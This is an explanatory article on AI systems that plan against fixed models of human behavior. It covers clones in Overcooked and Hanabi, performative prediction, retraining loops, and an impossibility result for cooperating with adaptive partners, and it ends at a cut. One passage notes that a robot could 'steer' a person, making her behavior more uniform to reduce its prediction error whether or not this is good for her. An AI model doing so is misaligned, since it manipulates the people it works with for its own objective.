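# AI plans built on a fixed model of human behavior, and what happens when people adapt

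## How an AI plans against a fixed model of a person

Human-AI coordination is the study of AI systems that share a task with people, such as a robot that helps with the washing-up, a program that joins a stranger in a team game, or a chat assistant that works through a problem with its user over several messages. The system's best action depends on what the person will do next, so its designers need to predict human behavior. A common method is to record how people behave, fit a model to the recordings, and compute the plan that works best with that model. The model then stays fixed while real people learn how the system behaves and change their own behavior, so the system ends up using a plan optimized for behavior that differs from theirs.

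### Agents, policies and games

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the current situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The sum of the rewards over time is the return, and the aim of training is to make it large. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, whereas a reward does not show which action the agent should have taken.

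A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. People have policies in this sense too. A human model is a policy that someone has written, or learned from data, to predict what a person will do. It is fixed if its rule does not change in response to how the AI behaves.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a problem with one agent. It lists the possible states and actions, the reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a slippery corridor of three cells. A step succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell gives a reward of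 1, and each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward by a tenth. The best policy is to keep walking toward the last cell, which is worth about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the far end. Every finite problem of this kind has a best policy, and standard methods find it exactly for small ones.

With a second decision maker, the problem becomes a game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. A best response is a policy that earns the most reward against a given policy of the other player, and several policies may tie.

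Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself. It has worked very well in chess and Go, but much less well as preparation for teamwork with strangers. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own and must rely on a limited supply of hints. Programs that play it with their own copies average as much as 24.61 points out of 25, according to Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, but such programs tend to do poorly with unfamiliar teammates. One reason, according to Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, is that Hanabi agents trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. This code is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways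 to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both players follow it.

### The clone as part of the environment

Using data from people is one way to avoid private codes. Carroll and colleagues tried a method for using such data in a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked, and the method has since become a standard point of comparison.

Researchers start with recordings of pairs of people doing the task together. They split each recording into two streams, one per player, that list each situation and the action the player took in it. They then use behavior cloning, which learns a model of human behavior by supervised prediction of the recorded actions. A neural network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for every possible action, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the actions people took. The researchers then freeze this clone and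 place it inside the simulator. Whenever the agent acts, the clone acts too, and the simulator returns the next state. Finally, the researchers train the agent in this simulator with an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For the agent, the clone is now on a par with the slippery floor of the corridor. Let c(h | s) be the probability that the clone takes action h in state s, and let T be the rules of the task when both actions are known. The chance of reaching state s′ after the agent's action a is then

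P(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ c(h | s) × T(s′ | s, a, h)

To predict the result of each of its own actions, the AI averages over everything the clone (its fixed model of the person) might do, weighted by how likely it is. It averages the reward in the same way. The human's action is then no longer a variable, so the problem becomes a Markov decision process with the AI as the only decision maker. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policy of this reduced problem is exactly a best response to the clone, but the proof requires the clone's policy to stay fixed.

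A fixed model of the person is attractive because it gives "the best policy" a definite meaning. When both players are learning, neither has a best policy on its own, because what is best for each depends on what the other does. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a small game that illustrates this difficulty. Two players choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Person plays A | Person plays B | Person plays C |
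| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| AI plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| AI plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the three letters is a possible convention, and two players who cannot talk have no sure way of settling on the same one. An agent paired with a frozen clone only has to find the best response to the clone's fixed behavior. If the clone picks each letter a third of the time, A earns the agent −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33, so the best response is C. If the clone always picks A, the best response is A, which earns 10. In larger tasks, the agent can also practice with the clone for far more rounds than any volunteer would agree to play.

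Planning against a fixed model of a person can produce systems that help real people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for the block-building game Minecraft that has to work out which house the other player wants from that player's moves. The helper can't see this goal, so its problem is partially observable, but a fixed human policy still reduces it to a problem with one decision maker. The human model finished 71% of the house in about 200 actions when building alone, and 80% in 158 actions with the helper. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the helper.

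A fixed model of a person can still respond to its partner. Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins for human Hanabi players, starting by cloning play from 101,096 two-player games and a separate set of three-player games. These stand-ins have a memory of the current game, and an odd hint from a teammate changes what they do next. But their way of reacting stays fixed, and they have no memory of earlier games, so the thousandth game with the same odd teammate starts just like the first. Garrido-Merchán's result extends to partners with a finite memory. That memory becomes part of the state, and the agent may or may not be able to observe it.

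### Three sources of failure

Suppose a robot washes dishes while a person dries them, and its designers cloned the drying from recordings of two people at a sink.

The clone may mispredict people even in familiar situations, which is model error. For example, it may predict that the person picks up each plate as soon as it lands in the rack, when she often lets a few drip first. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect of such errors in chat, where a simulated user takes the place of the clone. They trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to role-play a person, which tends to produce overly cooperative, well-structured messages. The other was the same model after further training on messages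 from real users. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant that practiced with the role-playing model was no better than the untrained version. People preferred it 51% of the time, although it had earned higher rewards with its own simulated user. The figure rose to 58% for the assistant that practiced with the model trained on real users' messages. On an automated benchmark, making the simulated user a larger model brought further gains only when it was trained on real users' messages, which suggests that the lack of human data was a greater limit than computing power.

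Even the best simulated users fall short of behaving like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 451 people took the simulated user's place in 165 tasks from a common test of AI agents. On a 100-point index of likeness to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while humans scored 92.7.

Induced shift is a different problem. It occurs when the AI's actions lead to situations that are rare or absent in the human data, where the human model is unreliable. For example, the robot washes faster than any person, and soon there are forty wet plates on the counter, more than in any recording. The clone still outputs a probability for each action, but these are guesses, and the robot bases its plan on them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) raises the same concern about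 games played only between humans, which probably leave sizable regions of possible play unexplored.

In response shift, the AI's behavior changes the person's policy. After a week she knows that the robot always starts with the glasses, so she lays out a cloth for them in advance. The sink and dishes are the same as in the recordings, but her rule is new. She has become what researchers call an adaptive partner, a person or program that changes its play in response to the other player. Her change saves time, but if the robot had chipped a glass on the second day, she might have begun to inspect everything it washed, which would have slowed the work. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, agents trained on human data likely miss this kind of loss of trust and its effect on effort and strategy. More recordings of human pairs can reduce model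 error, but they won't include the forty plates or her week with the robot.

The three-letter game shows how response shift can raise a team's reward but still leave it lower than it could be. An agent trained against the random clone always plays C and forecasts a reward of 1.33 per round. A person who notices this will also play C, and both then earn 4, triple the forecast. But C has the lowest reward of the three conventions, and the pair stays there because the agent never switches and she gains nothing by switching alone.

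In a common-payoff game, a person who switches to a better reply raises both players' rewards by definition. Her adapting can still cause harm if she misreads the agent, if the reward omits real burdens on her, such as effort or annoyance, or if both players change at once. For example, if she plays A while the agent plays B, and each then copies the other's last move, they mismatch again and lose another 20. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL* that a robot planning as if a person will not change can cause further changes in her policy, and that the pair may then oscillate or drift without settling on a convention.

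### Why a wrong expectation costs more in a team

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to compare competition and teamwork. In both, the AI moves first and the person replies, and each can go left or right.

In the zero-sum tree the person is an opponent, so a careful planner values each branch by the reply that is worst for the AI. The right-hand branch is worth 3, more than the left, so the AI goes right. The person mistakenly goes right as well, and the AI earns 7. In the common-payoff tree the planner values each branch by the best result the two can reach together. The left-hand branch offers 8, so the AI goes left. The person should then go right but goes left, and both earn 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. The planner overrated the person's skill in both trees, and the AI earned 4 points more than expected with an opponent and 7 fewer with a teammate.

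The asymmetry arises because an agent that plans for its opponent's most damaging reply can only be surprised by a better result than it expected, while an agent that plans for a perfect teammate can only be surprised by a worse one. Planning with a clone reduces the asymmetry, since the agent then expects typical human play and the result can be better or worse than expected.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an AI can also fall back on a policy that needs no model of the human. Albrecht and colleagues describe this minimax policy, which guarantees a certain average reward whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move with probability one third and breaks even on average against anyone. A team has no comparable fallback. In the game with three letters, the most any policy can guarantee is 0, by always playing C, while players who agree on A can get 10.

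Skilled agents can still fail to coordinate when they haven't agreed on a convention. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

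An agent that plays a best response to a clone of its opponent gives up the protection that a minimax policy provides in zero-sum games. If the clone of a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, the best response is to always play paper. An opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win every round.

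## What theory says when a plan changes the behavior it predicts

Planning with a clone produces a forecast as well as a policy: the average reward the AI would earn if people behaved like the clone. The gap between this forecast and the reward with a real person can be split into two parts. Let V(π, h) be the average reward when the AI follows policy π and the person follows policy h. Write c for the clone, h₀ for the person's policy before she has met the AI, and h₁ for her policy once she has adapted to it. Then

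V(π, h₁) − V(π, c) = [V(π, h₀) − V(π, c)] + [V(π, h₁) − V(π, h₀)]

The left side is the actual reward minus the forecast. The first bracket is the effect of model error, which here includes the clone's bad predictions in unfamiliar situations that the AI creates. The second bracket is the effect of the person's response. A perfect clone of h₀ removes the model error but does not reduce the response effect.

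### A robot at a narrow door

The response effect can be positive or negative. Suppose a robot and a person keep meeting at a door wide enough for one. Both receive 1 if exactly one of them goes, −1 if both go and collide, and 0 if both wait. The clone goes 20% of the time, as people did in the recordings. Going therefore gives the robot an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, while waiting gives it 0.2, so its best response is to go every time.

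After a few collisions the person may learn to wait. The team then earns 1, which is 0.4 more than the forecast. Or she may get tired of giving way and start going half the time, hoping the robot will yield. The team then earns 0, which is 0.6 less than the forecast. By the shared payoff this is a mistake, since waiting would earn 1, but that payoff leaves out her annoyance.

Model error and the response effect can also cancel. If people who have never met the robot actually go 30% of the time, the robot earns 0.4 with them, and model error accounts for −0.2. If the person then becomes a little more careful and goes 20% of the time, her response adds 0.2, and the team earns the 0.6 that was forecast. The designers might conclude that their clone was right. To tell the two effects apart, they would have to measure the reward in the first few encounters, before she has adapted, and again some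 weeks later.

### The precedent in economics

Economists met this problem half a century ago, when governments used large statistical models to compare policies. The models consisted of equations, fitted to past data, for things like household spending and business investment. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy variables and left the equations as they were. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the equations summarize decisions people made under the old policy, with expectations that suited it. Under a new policy, people's expectations and decisions change, so the equations no longer hold. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, concerns only the response effect, which is the change from the true old behavior to the true new behavior. Lucas set aside errors in estimating the old behavior.

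One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard studies estimated its effect as if firms believed the credit would last forever. But a government fighting a recession offers it temporarily, and firms that know this hurry to invest before it ends. Using plausible figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would have about seven times the effect the standard method gave. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect was about 4.5 times as large as the standard estimate.

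Lucas also explained why models with this flaw could forecast well. Forecasters kept refitting their equations to recent data, and because people usually adapt slowly, a newly fitted equation is roughly right for the near future. That accuracy is not evidence that the equation can predict how people will respond to a policy they haven't experienced. Similarly, a clone that predicts new recordings of human pairs very accurately may be bad at predicting what a person does after a month with the robot.

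His remedy was to model what people want and expect, and to derive their behavior from that. He thought this would work for policies that follow a stable, well-understood rule, but he saw little hope of forecasting the effects of improvised ones. If the analogy holds, people's responses should be easier to predict when they can easily understand the AI's behavior.

### Predictions that change their own target

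Like those forecasters, machine-learning engineers often retrain the model on fresh data. Retraining can fail completely in the door example. Suppose the person goes 50% of the time when the robot always goes, and 20% of the time when it always waits. The designers repeatedly record her behavior, fit a new clone and compute a new best response.

| Robot's policy | Forecast from the latest clone | Person's rate of going | Actual reward | Policy after retraining |
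| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go | 0.6 | 50% | 0 | Always wait |
| Always wait | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2 | Always go |

The robot alternates forever and the team averages 0.1, although a robot that always waited would earn 0.2. Each clone in the cycle is accurate for the data it was trained on, but the designers use it to compare both policies, and that data shows how people behave under only one of them.

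Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a customer risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that predictions can also defeat themselves, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app forecast light traffic there.

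The theory starts from a distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the data D(θ) that people generate once that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or prediction error, on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that results from deploying it, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. Neither property implies the other, because stability compares models on fixed data, while optimality lets the data change with the model.

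Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX. μ is the feature's real influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Setting both to 0.2 gives the following results.

| Model | Formula for θ | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
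| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static (ignores its own influence) | μ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | μ / (1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | μ / (1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the static model from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and on toward the stable 0.25, where predictions match outcomes. The optimal model has a lower error even though its predictions are systematically exaggerated, because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. A robot could also steer, reducing its prediction errors by making a person's behavior more uniform, whether or not that is good for her.

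Retraining works for the coin because the coin responds only mildly to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. They assume that the loss curves upward everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ, so each data set has a single best model. They also assume that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If the loss also doesn't vary too quickly with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together.

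Each of these assumptions is necessary for the guarantee. For example, if the loss is linear, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly people respond.

The door example violates the sensitivity condition for every value of ε. If the person goes with probability q, the robot's expected reward is 1 − 2q for going and q for waiting, so it goes whenever the clone's q is below one third. A tiny change in the clone's q near one third reverses the robot's policy, which changes the person's probability of going from 50% to 20%. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever someone acts on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the actual chance jumps at that threshold.

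Farina and Perdomo also found a way to get stability without assuming anything about how people respond. They use a no-regret learner, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model for the data it has seen. They proved that if the designers keep all the models such a learner has produced and pick one at random for each use, the mixture is stable. With squared error, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch is enough. But the best single model is the best only for data that people generated in response to other models, which limits what low regret can guarantee with an adaptive partner.

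That limit matters in the door example. A clone trained on all past encounters settles on an estimate that the person goes one third of the time. When its estimate is slightly lower, the robot goes, the person goes 50% of the time, and the estimate rises. When it is slightly higher, the robot waits, she goes 20% of the time, and the estimate falls. The robot ends up going in four ninths of the rounds. The clone's estimate is right on average, and it predicts a reward of 0.33 for either policy. But the team earns 0.11, because she is most likely to go in the rounds when the robot goes. Predictions can therefore be stable while the team does worse than it would if the robot always waited.

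### From predictions to policies

People at a door respond to what the robot does and never see its clone. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the environment depend on the policy, and they name human-AI cooperation as a standard example. In the equation for an AI acting beside a clone, the fixed probabilities c(h | s) become probabilities that change with the AI's policy π:

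P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ c_π(h | s) × T(s′ | s, a, h)

A stable policy is now a best response to the behavior it brings about, and an optimal policy earns the most after people have responded. The two can earn very different amounts. Once the pair in the game with three letters has settled on C, new recordings contain only C, so retraining returns the same policy and correctly forecasts earnings of 4. If the agent always played A and she followed, both would earn 10, but there is no sign of this in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

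Even reaching a stable policy is harder here than in ordinary prediction. The best response to a fixed partner is usually to take one action all the time, even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives, so policies tend to change abruptly when the partner's behavior changes. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, which makes the best policy change gradually as the environment changes.

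A similar penalty stops the robot at the door from endlessly alternating between always going and always waiting. Suppose the robot goes with probability p, and the person's rate of going rises evenly from 20% to 50% as p rises from 0 to 1. A stable policy now exists at p = 0.44, where the team earns 0.333, and the optimal policy is at p = 0.39, where it earns 0.336. Ordinary retraining still reaches neither, because the robot's best response is to always go or always wait unless the person's rate is exactly one third. If the designers subtract p²/2 from the reward during planning, the robot settles at p = 0.21. The team then earns 0.31, slightly less than under either policy.

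Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining always converges if the penalty is strong enough and the environment responds smoothly, but the penalty their proof calls for is very large. For a problem with ten states, rewards that lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, and transition probabilities with a sensitivity of only 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 1.9 million, which would outweigh any ordinary reward.

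Their simulations were more encouraging. A learner guided a token across a grid while simulated followers could override its moves for a small loss of reward. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining settled when the followers changed their behavior gradually, but never when they switched abruptly to whatever looked best. The followers were formulas that reacted to the learner's current policy, so the experiment shows that abrupt responses can keep retraining from settling, but not how abruptly people respond.

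Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm tries slightly altered versions of the current policy, compares the rewards after the environment has responded to each, and moves in the direction that appears to increase the reward. It was the first method proven to get close to an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in policy and that every state be visited regularly. The algorithm also adds a bonus for random behavior, and an optimum is guaranteed only if this bonus outweighs the environment's shift.

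These conditions are hard to meet when people and machines coordinate. Suppose the agent and the person are both playing C, and the agent begins to mix in some A. A person who always plays her best reply switches to A only when the agent plays it more than two sevenths of the time. Until then, the team's reward falls from 4 to about 2.9. Small experiments around C would therefore lead the agent back to C. To reach the better convention, the agent would have to deliberately accept a lower reward for a while. Comparing policies is also slow with human partners, because the agent has to keep each altered policy in place until they have adapted to it.

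### The part of behavior that does not depend on the AI

The convergence results for prediction mostly cover AI systems with a weak influence on people. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence, assuming that people's behavior has some component that does not depend on the model. He writes the average outcome as αf\* + βf, where f\* is this stable signal, f is the current prediction, and α and β are their strengths. If the designers retrain with squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, each round gives

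new f = (αf\* + β × old f) / (1 + δ)

If the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, the starting point matters less each round and f approaches αf\* / (1 + δ − β). For example, suppose the stable signal has strength α = 0.1 and the model's own influence has strength β = 2. Without a penalty, errors double every round. With a penalty of δ = 4, errors shrink to two fifths of their previous size each round, and the predictions settle at one third of the true signal αf\*, which is too small but keeps everything ranked in the right order.

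Recovering a ranking is useful when only the order matters. For example, a dishwashing robot may need to learn which items its partner prefers to dry first. If it keeps handing her the items it expects her to choose, the recordings will mostly reflect the robot's own behavior, but penalized retraining can still recover her ranking.

The result helps less with coordination. At the door, the best policy depends on whether the person goes more or less than one third of the time, so the robot needs the actual rate. Hardt shows how to recover the scale from three successive models, provided the strength of the influence stays constant. If the influence varies between situations, the scaling varies too, and even the ranking can be wrong. In a pure convention, such as which side to pass on, there may be no stable signal, because what the person does depends entirely on what they expect the robot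 to do.

### Retraining with people who remember

Retraining on fresh human-AI data has advantages over relying on old recordings of human pairs, because the new data include situations that only the AI creates, such as the forty wet plates, and show how people behave once they know the AI. If people respond mildly and smoothly, a few rounds of retraining may be enough. The designers must still choose whose data to use. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. This could happen with a robot tested on a few cooperative volunteers.

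A person who learns also violates the basic theory's assumption, made by Perdomo and colleagues, that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. A person who collided with the robot last week will treat it differently from someone who has always passed it safely, even if its policy today is identical. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the response depend on people's current behavior as well as on the model, and they found conditions under which retraining still converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this version as a Markov decision process in which the state is people's current behavior and each action deploys a model.

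Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, extended the idea to policies, with users of a chatbot or a recommender system as examples. They assume that if the AI keeps one policy, environments that started out different become more alike each round, until their history no longer matters. This will be true of some people, but it may not hold when people lose trust. Someone who starts using another door after colliding with a robot gets no chance to notice that the robot has improved.

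People also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a new job or a sore knee. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for this by letting the distribution map vary over time, and compares the learner with a moving sequence of stable or optimal models. Hardt's analysis shows that when people's responses keep changing, the starting point can stop affecting the results of retraining even though retraining never settles on one model.

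Memory also affects how often the designers should retrain. Rank and colleagues studied a delayed method that keeps each policy in place for several rounds so the environment can adjust before the next update. They also developed a version that combines data from several rounds. In their simulations, this version converged significantly faster than the earlier methods.

In the door example, retraining less often makes things worse. Suppose the person moves only a tenth of the way each day toward the rate she would eventually adopt, which is 50% if the robot always goes and 20% if it always waits. Daily retraining keeps her rate near one third, where the robot's two policies earn about the same, and the team averages about 0.32. With monthly retraining, she has time to settle into each response, and the average drops to about 0.22. With still longer gaps, it approaches the 0.1 of the original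 cycle. The right interval depends on how fast she learns, which a fixed human model does not describe.

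## Why no learning rule can cooperate with every partner who adapts

Instead of retraining a clone between uses, designers could give the AI no model of the person and let it learn about them during play. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that no learning rule can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner, even among partners who always forgive the AI's early mistakes.

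### Two ways to measure regret

The setting is a repeated matrix game, in which two players face the same table of rewards in every round, as in the game with three letters. The AI knows the table but not the partner's policy, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Play goes on forever, and the aim is a high long-run average reward.

A learning rule uses the history of play to set the probabilities for the AI's next action. The benchmark is a short list of simple policies, called experts, such as "always play A". A good rule should eventually earn about as much as the best expert, without knowing in advance which one that is, and any shortfall is called regret.

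External regret holds the partner's moves fixed. If the AI played a₁, a₂, … while the partner played b₁, b₂, …, and G is the reward from the table, then

external regret = max over experts e of the average of [G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)]

Adaptive regret allows for the partner reacting differently to a different policy. With V(π, h) again standing for the average reward when the AI follows π and the partner follows h,

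adaptive regret = max over experts e of [V(e, h) − V(π, h)]

The two can disagree completely, as the robot at the door and the game with three letters show. The last row assumes that the person would follow the AI to A.

| AI's policy | Reward | External regret | Adaptive regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot always waits at the door | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Robot always goes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| AI always plays C | 4 | 0 | 6 |

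Always waiting is the better constant policy at the door, but its external regret is 0.4 because going would earn 0.6 if the person stayed as careful as she is with a robot that waits. In the letter game, external regret is zero because C is the best reply to C, and the comparison leaves out the 10 available with A.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced a closely related measure, policy regret, for a fixed number of rounds. They pointed out that external regret is based on an impossible situation, in which the learner plays different moves but the other player still reacts to the original ones. An algorithm can achieve low external regret by provoking the other player into behavior against which every alternative does equally badly.

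### A partner who never forgives

Loftin and Oliehoek open with a game in which the AI has two actions and the partner has three. The partner's extra action is safe and earns 1 whatever the AI does.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI plays Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The AI faces one of two partners. One plays X for as long as the AI does, but if the AI ever plays Y, this partner plays safe forever. The other does the same with X and Y exchanged. Game theorists call such policies grim triggers. If the AI knew which partner it faced, it could earn 2 per round with either.

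Without knowing which partner it has, the AI has to choose its first action blindly. The partner's first move reveals which of the two it is, but by then the AI may have played the wrong action, which limits its long-run average payoff to 1. If the AI plays X first with probability p, its expected long-run average is at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p with the partner who wants X, and at most 2 − p with the partner who wants Y. These two limits add up to 3, so the lower one can't exceed 3/2. The AI reaches 3/2 with either partner by flipping a coin to choose between X and Y and then sticking to the result. Its adaptive regret is therefore at least 1/2 with at least one of the partners.

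Loftin and Oliehoek think a partner could plausibly use a grim trigger even in teamwork, retreating to a safe option when the AI doesn't behave as expected at first. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar risk for conversational AI, whose human partner may disengage permanently.

### Partners who forgive

The AI fails with an unforgiving partner because it gets the information it needs too late. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore asked whether learning works when such partners are excluded.

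Earlier guarantees assumed that the partner was flexible, which is a strong form of forgiveness. With a flexible partner, the AI can evaluate each expert in a trial whose length doesn't depend on what happened before. Formally, each expert e has a long-run value μₑ. If the AI follows e for s rounds from any history, the expected gap between its average reward and μₑ is at most c/sʳ, for some constant c and some r above ¼. De Farias and Megiddo published an algorithm in 2003 that tries out the experts for longer and longer periods and eventually has no adaptive regret against flexible partners.

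But many natural ways of learning are not flexible. One is fictitious play, in which the partner counts how often the AI has taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Suppose the AI plays X for 100 rounds and then switches to Y. The partner keeps playing X until the AI has played Y as often as X, so the AI earns nothing for 100 rounds. If the AI had first played X for 1,000 rounds, it would earn nothing for 1,000 rounds. Y eventually earns 2 per round in both cases, but an AI that stopped after 500 rounds of Y in the second case would conclude that Y is worthless. Yet Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, consider this kind of learning more realistic for people than algorithms that guarantee low external regret.

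Loftin and Oliehoek therefore defined a weaker kind of forgiveness. A partner is open-ended if committing to a given expert forever leads to the same long-run average payoff, whatever happened before and however long the partner takes to adjust. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is fictitious play in common-payoff games when each expert repeats one action.

| Partner in the X and Y game | Open-ended | Flexible |
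| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | No | No |
| Fictitious play | Yes | No |
| Copies the AI's last move | Yes | Yes |

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem shows that open-endedness is not enough. For any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player in which every learning rule does badly with some open-ended partner. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the adaptive regret is at least

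½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. As δ goes to 0, the bound approaches 0.06 for 3 actions, 0.32 for 10 and 0.48 for 100.

The proof uses a pure coordination game, in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each expert repeats a single action forever. For any given learning rule, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner that exploits how that rule behaves. This partner starts by playing at random, which earns 1/N on average.

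Suppose the rule eventually settles on one action for good. The partner can calculate how long this will almost certainly take, and plays at random until then. If there are N actions, the AI has at most a 1/N probability of settling on at least one of them. After the random phase, the partner rewards only that action, by playing it whenever the AI played it in the previous round and playing at random otherwise. The AI has most likely settled on a different action by then, so it never discovers the reward. With ten actions, it earns about 0.2 at most, while the best expert would have earned 1.

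If the rule never stops exploring, the partner instead exploits its tendency to switch actions too soon. Each time the AI switches to a new action, the partner predicts how long the AI is likely to keep it, plays at random for that long, and only then begins to match it. By then the AI has almost always moved on. The AI would have earned 1 in the long run by keeping to any one action, but it sees only random play and earns about 0.1. The partner may have to lengthen this wait repeatedly, but it can keep the total chance of a wrong prediction below δ by making each prediction more certain than the last.

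A rule can also leave it to chance whether it settles. Let γ be the probability that it explores forever against random play, and write x for (N − 2)/N − δ. The partner designed for rules that settle causes a regret of at least x − γ, and the partner designed for rules that keep exploring causes at least γx. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, at γ = x/(1 + x), so whatever γ is, at least one of the partners causes a regret of at least x²/(1 + x). For ten actions this is about 0.36. The theorem uses x²/2, which is simpler but slightly lower.

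### How much the theorem rules out

By the theorem, every learning rule has a partner who defeats it, but no single partner defeats every rule. The partner in the proof has to know the AI's rule well enough to predict when the AI will switch actions. It also puts off coordinating, even though the delay lowers its own payoff as much as the AI's. Few people would do either. Against a partner who uses fictitious play in the same coordination game, the AI could pick any action, stay with it, and have zero adaptive regret. So a guarantee has to assume more about people than that they eventually forgive, but the theorem doesn't show that learning about them is impossible.

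The argument also has a technical gap. If a rule might not settle, the partner's calculation of how long to wait might never finish, so no computer could run that partner. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some computable rule can succeed with every computable, open-ended partner.

Real interactions are also finite, which limits both how long a commitment a partner can require and how much time the AI has to learn. A person who takes 1,000 encounters to adjust to a new policy could count as flexible, but a robot that meets her at a door twice a day would need more than a year to test one policy. A guarantee about the long run can therefore be of little use even when its assumptions hold.

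### Partners who adapt for a reason

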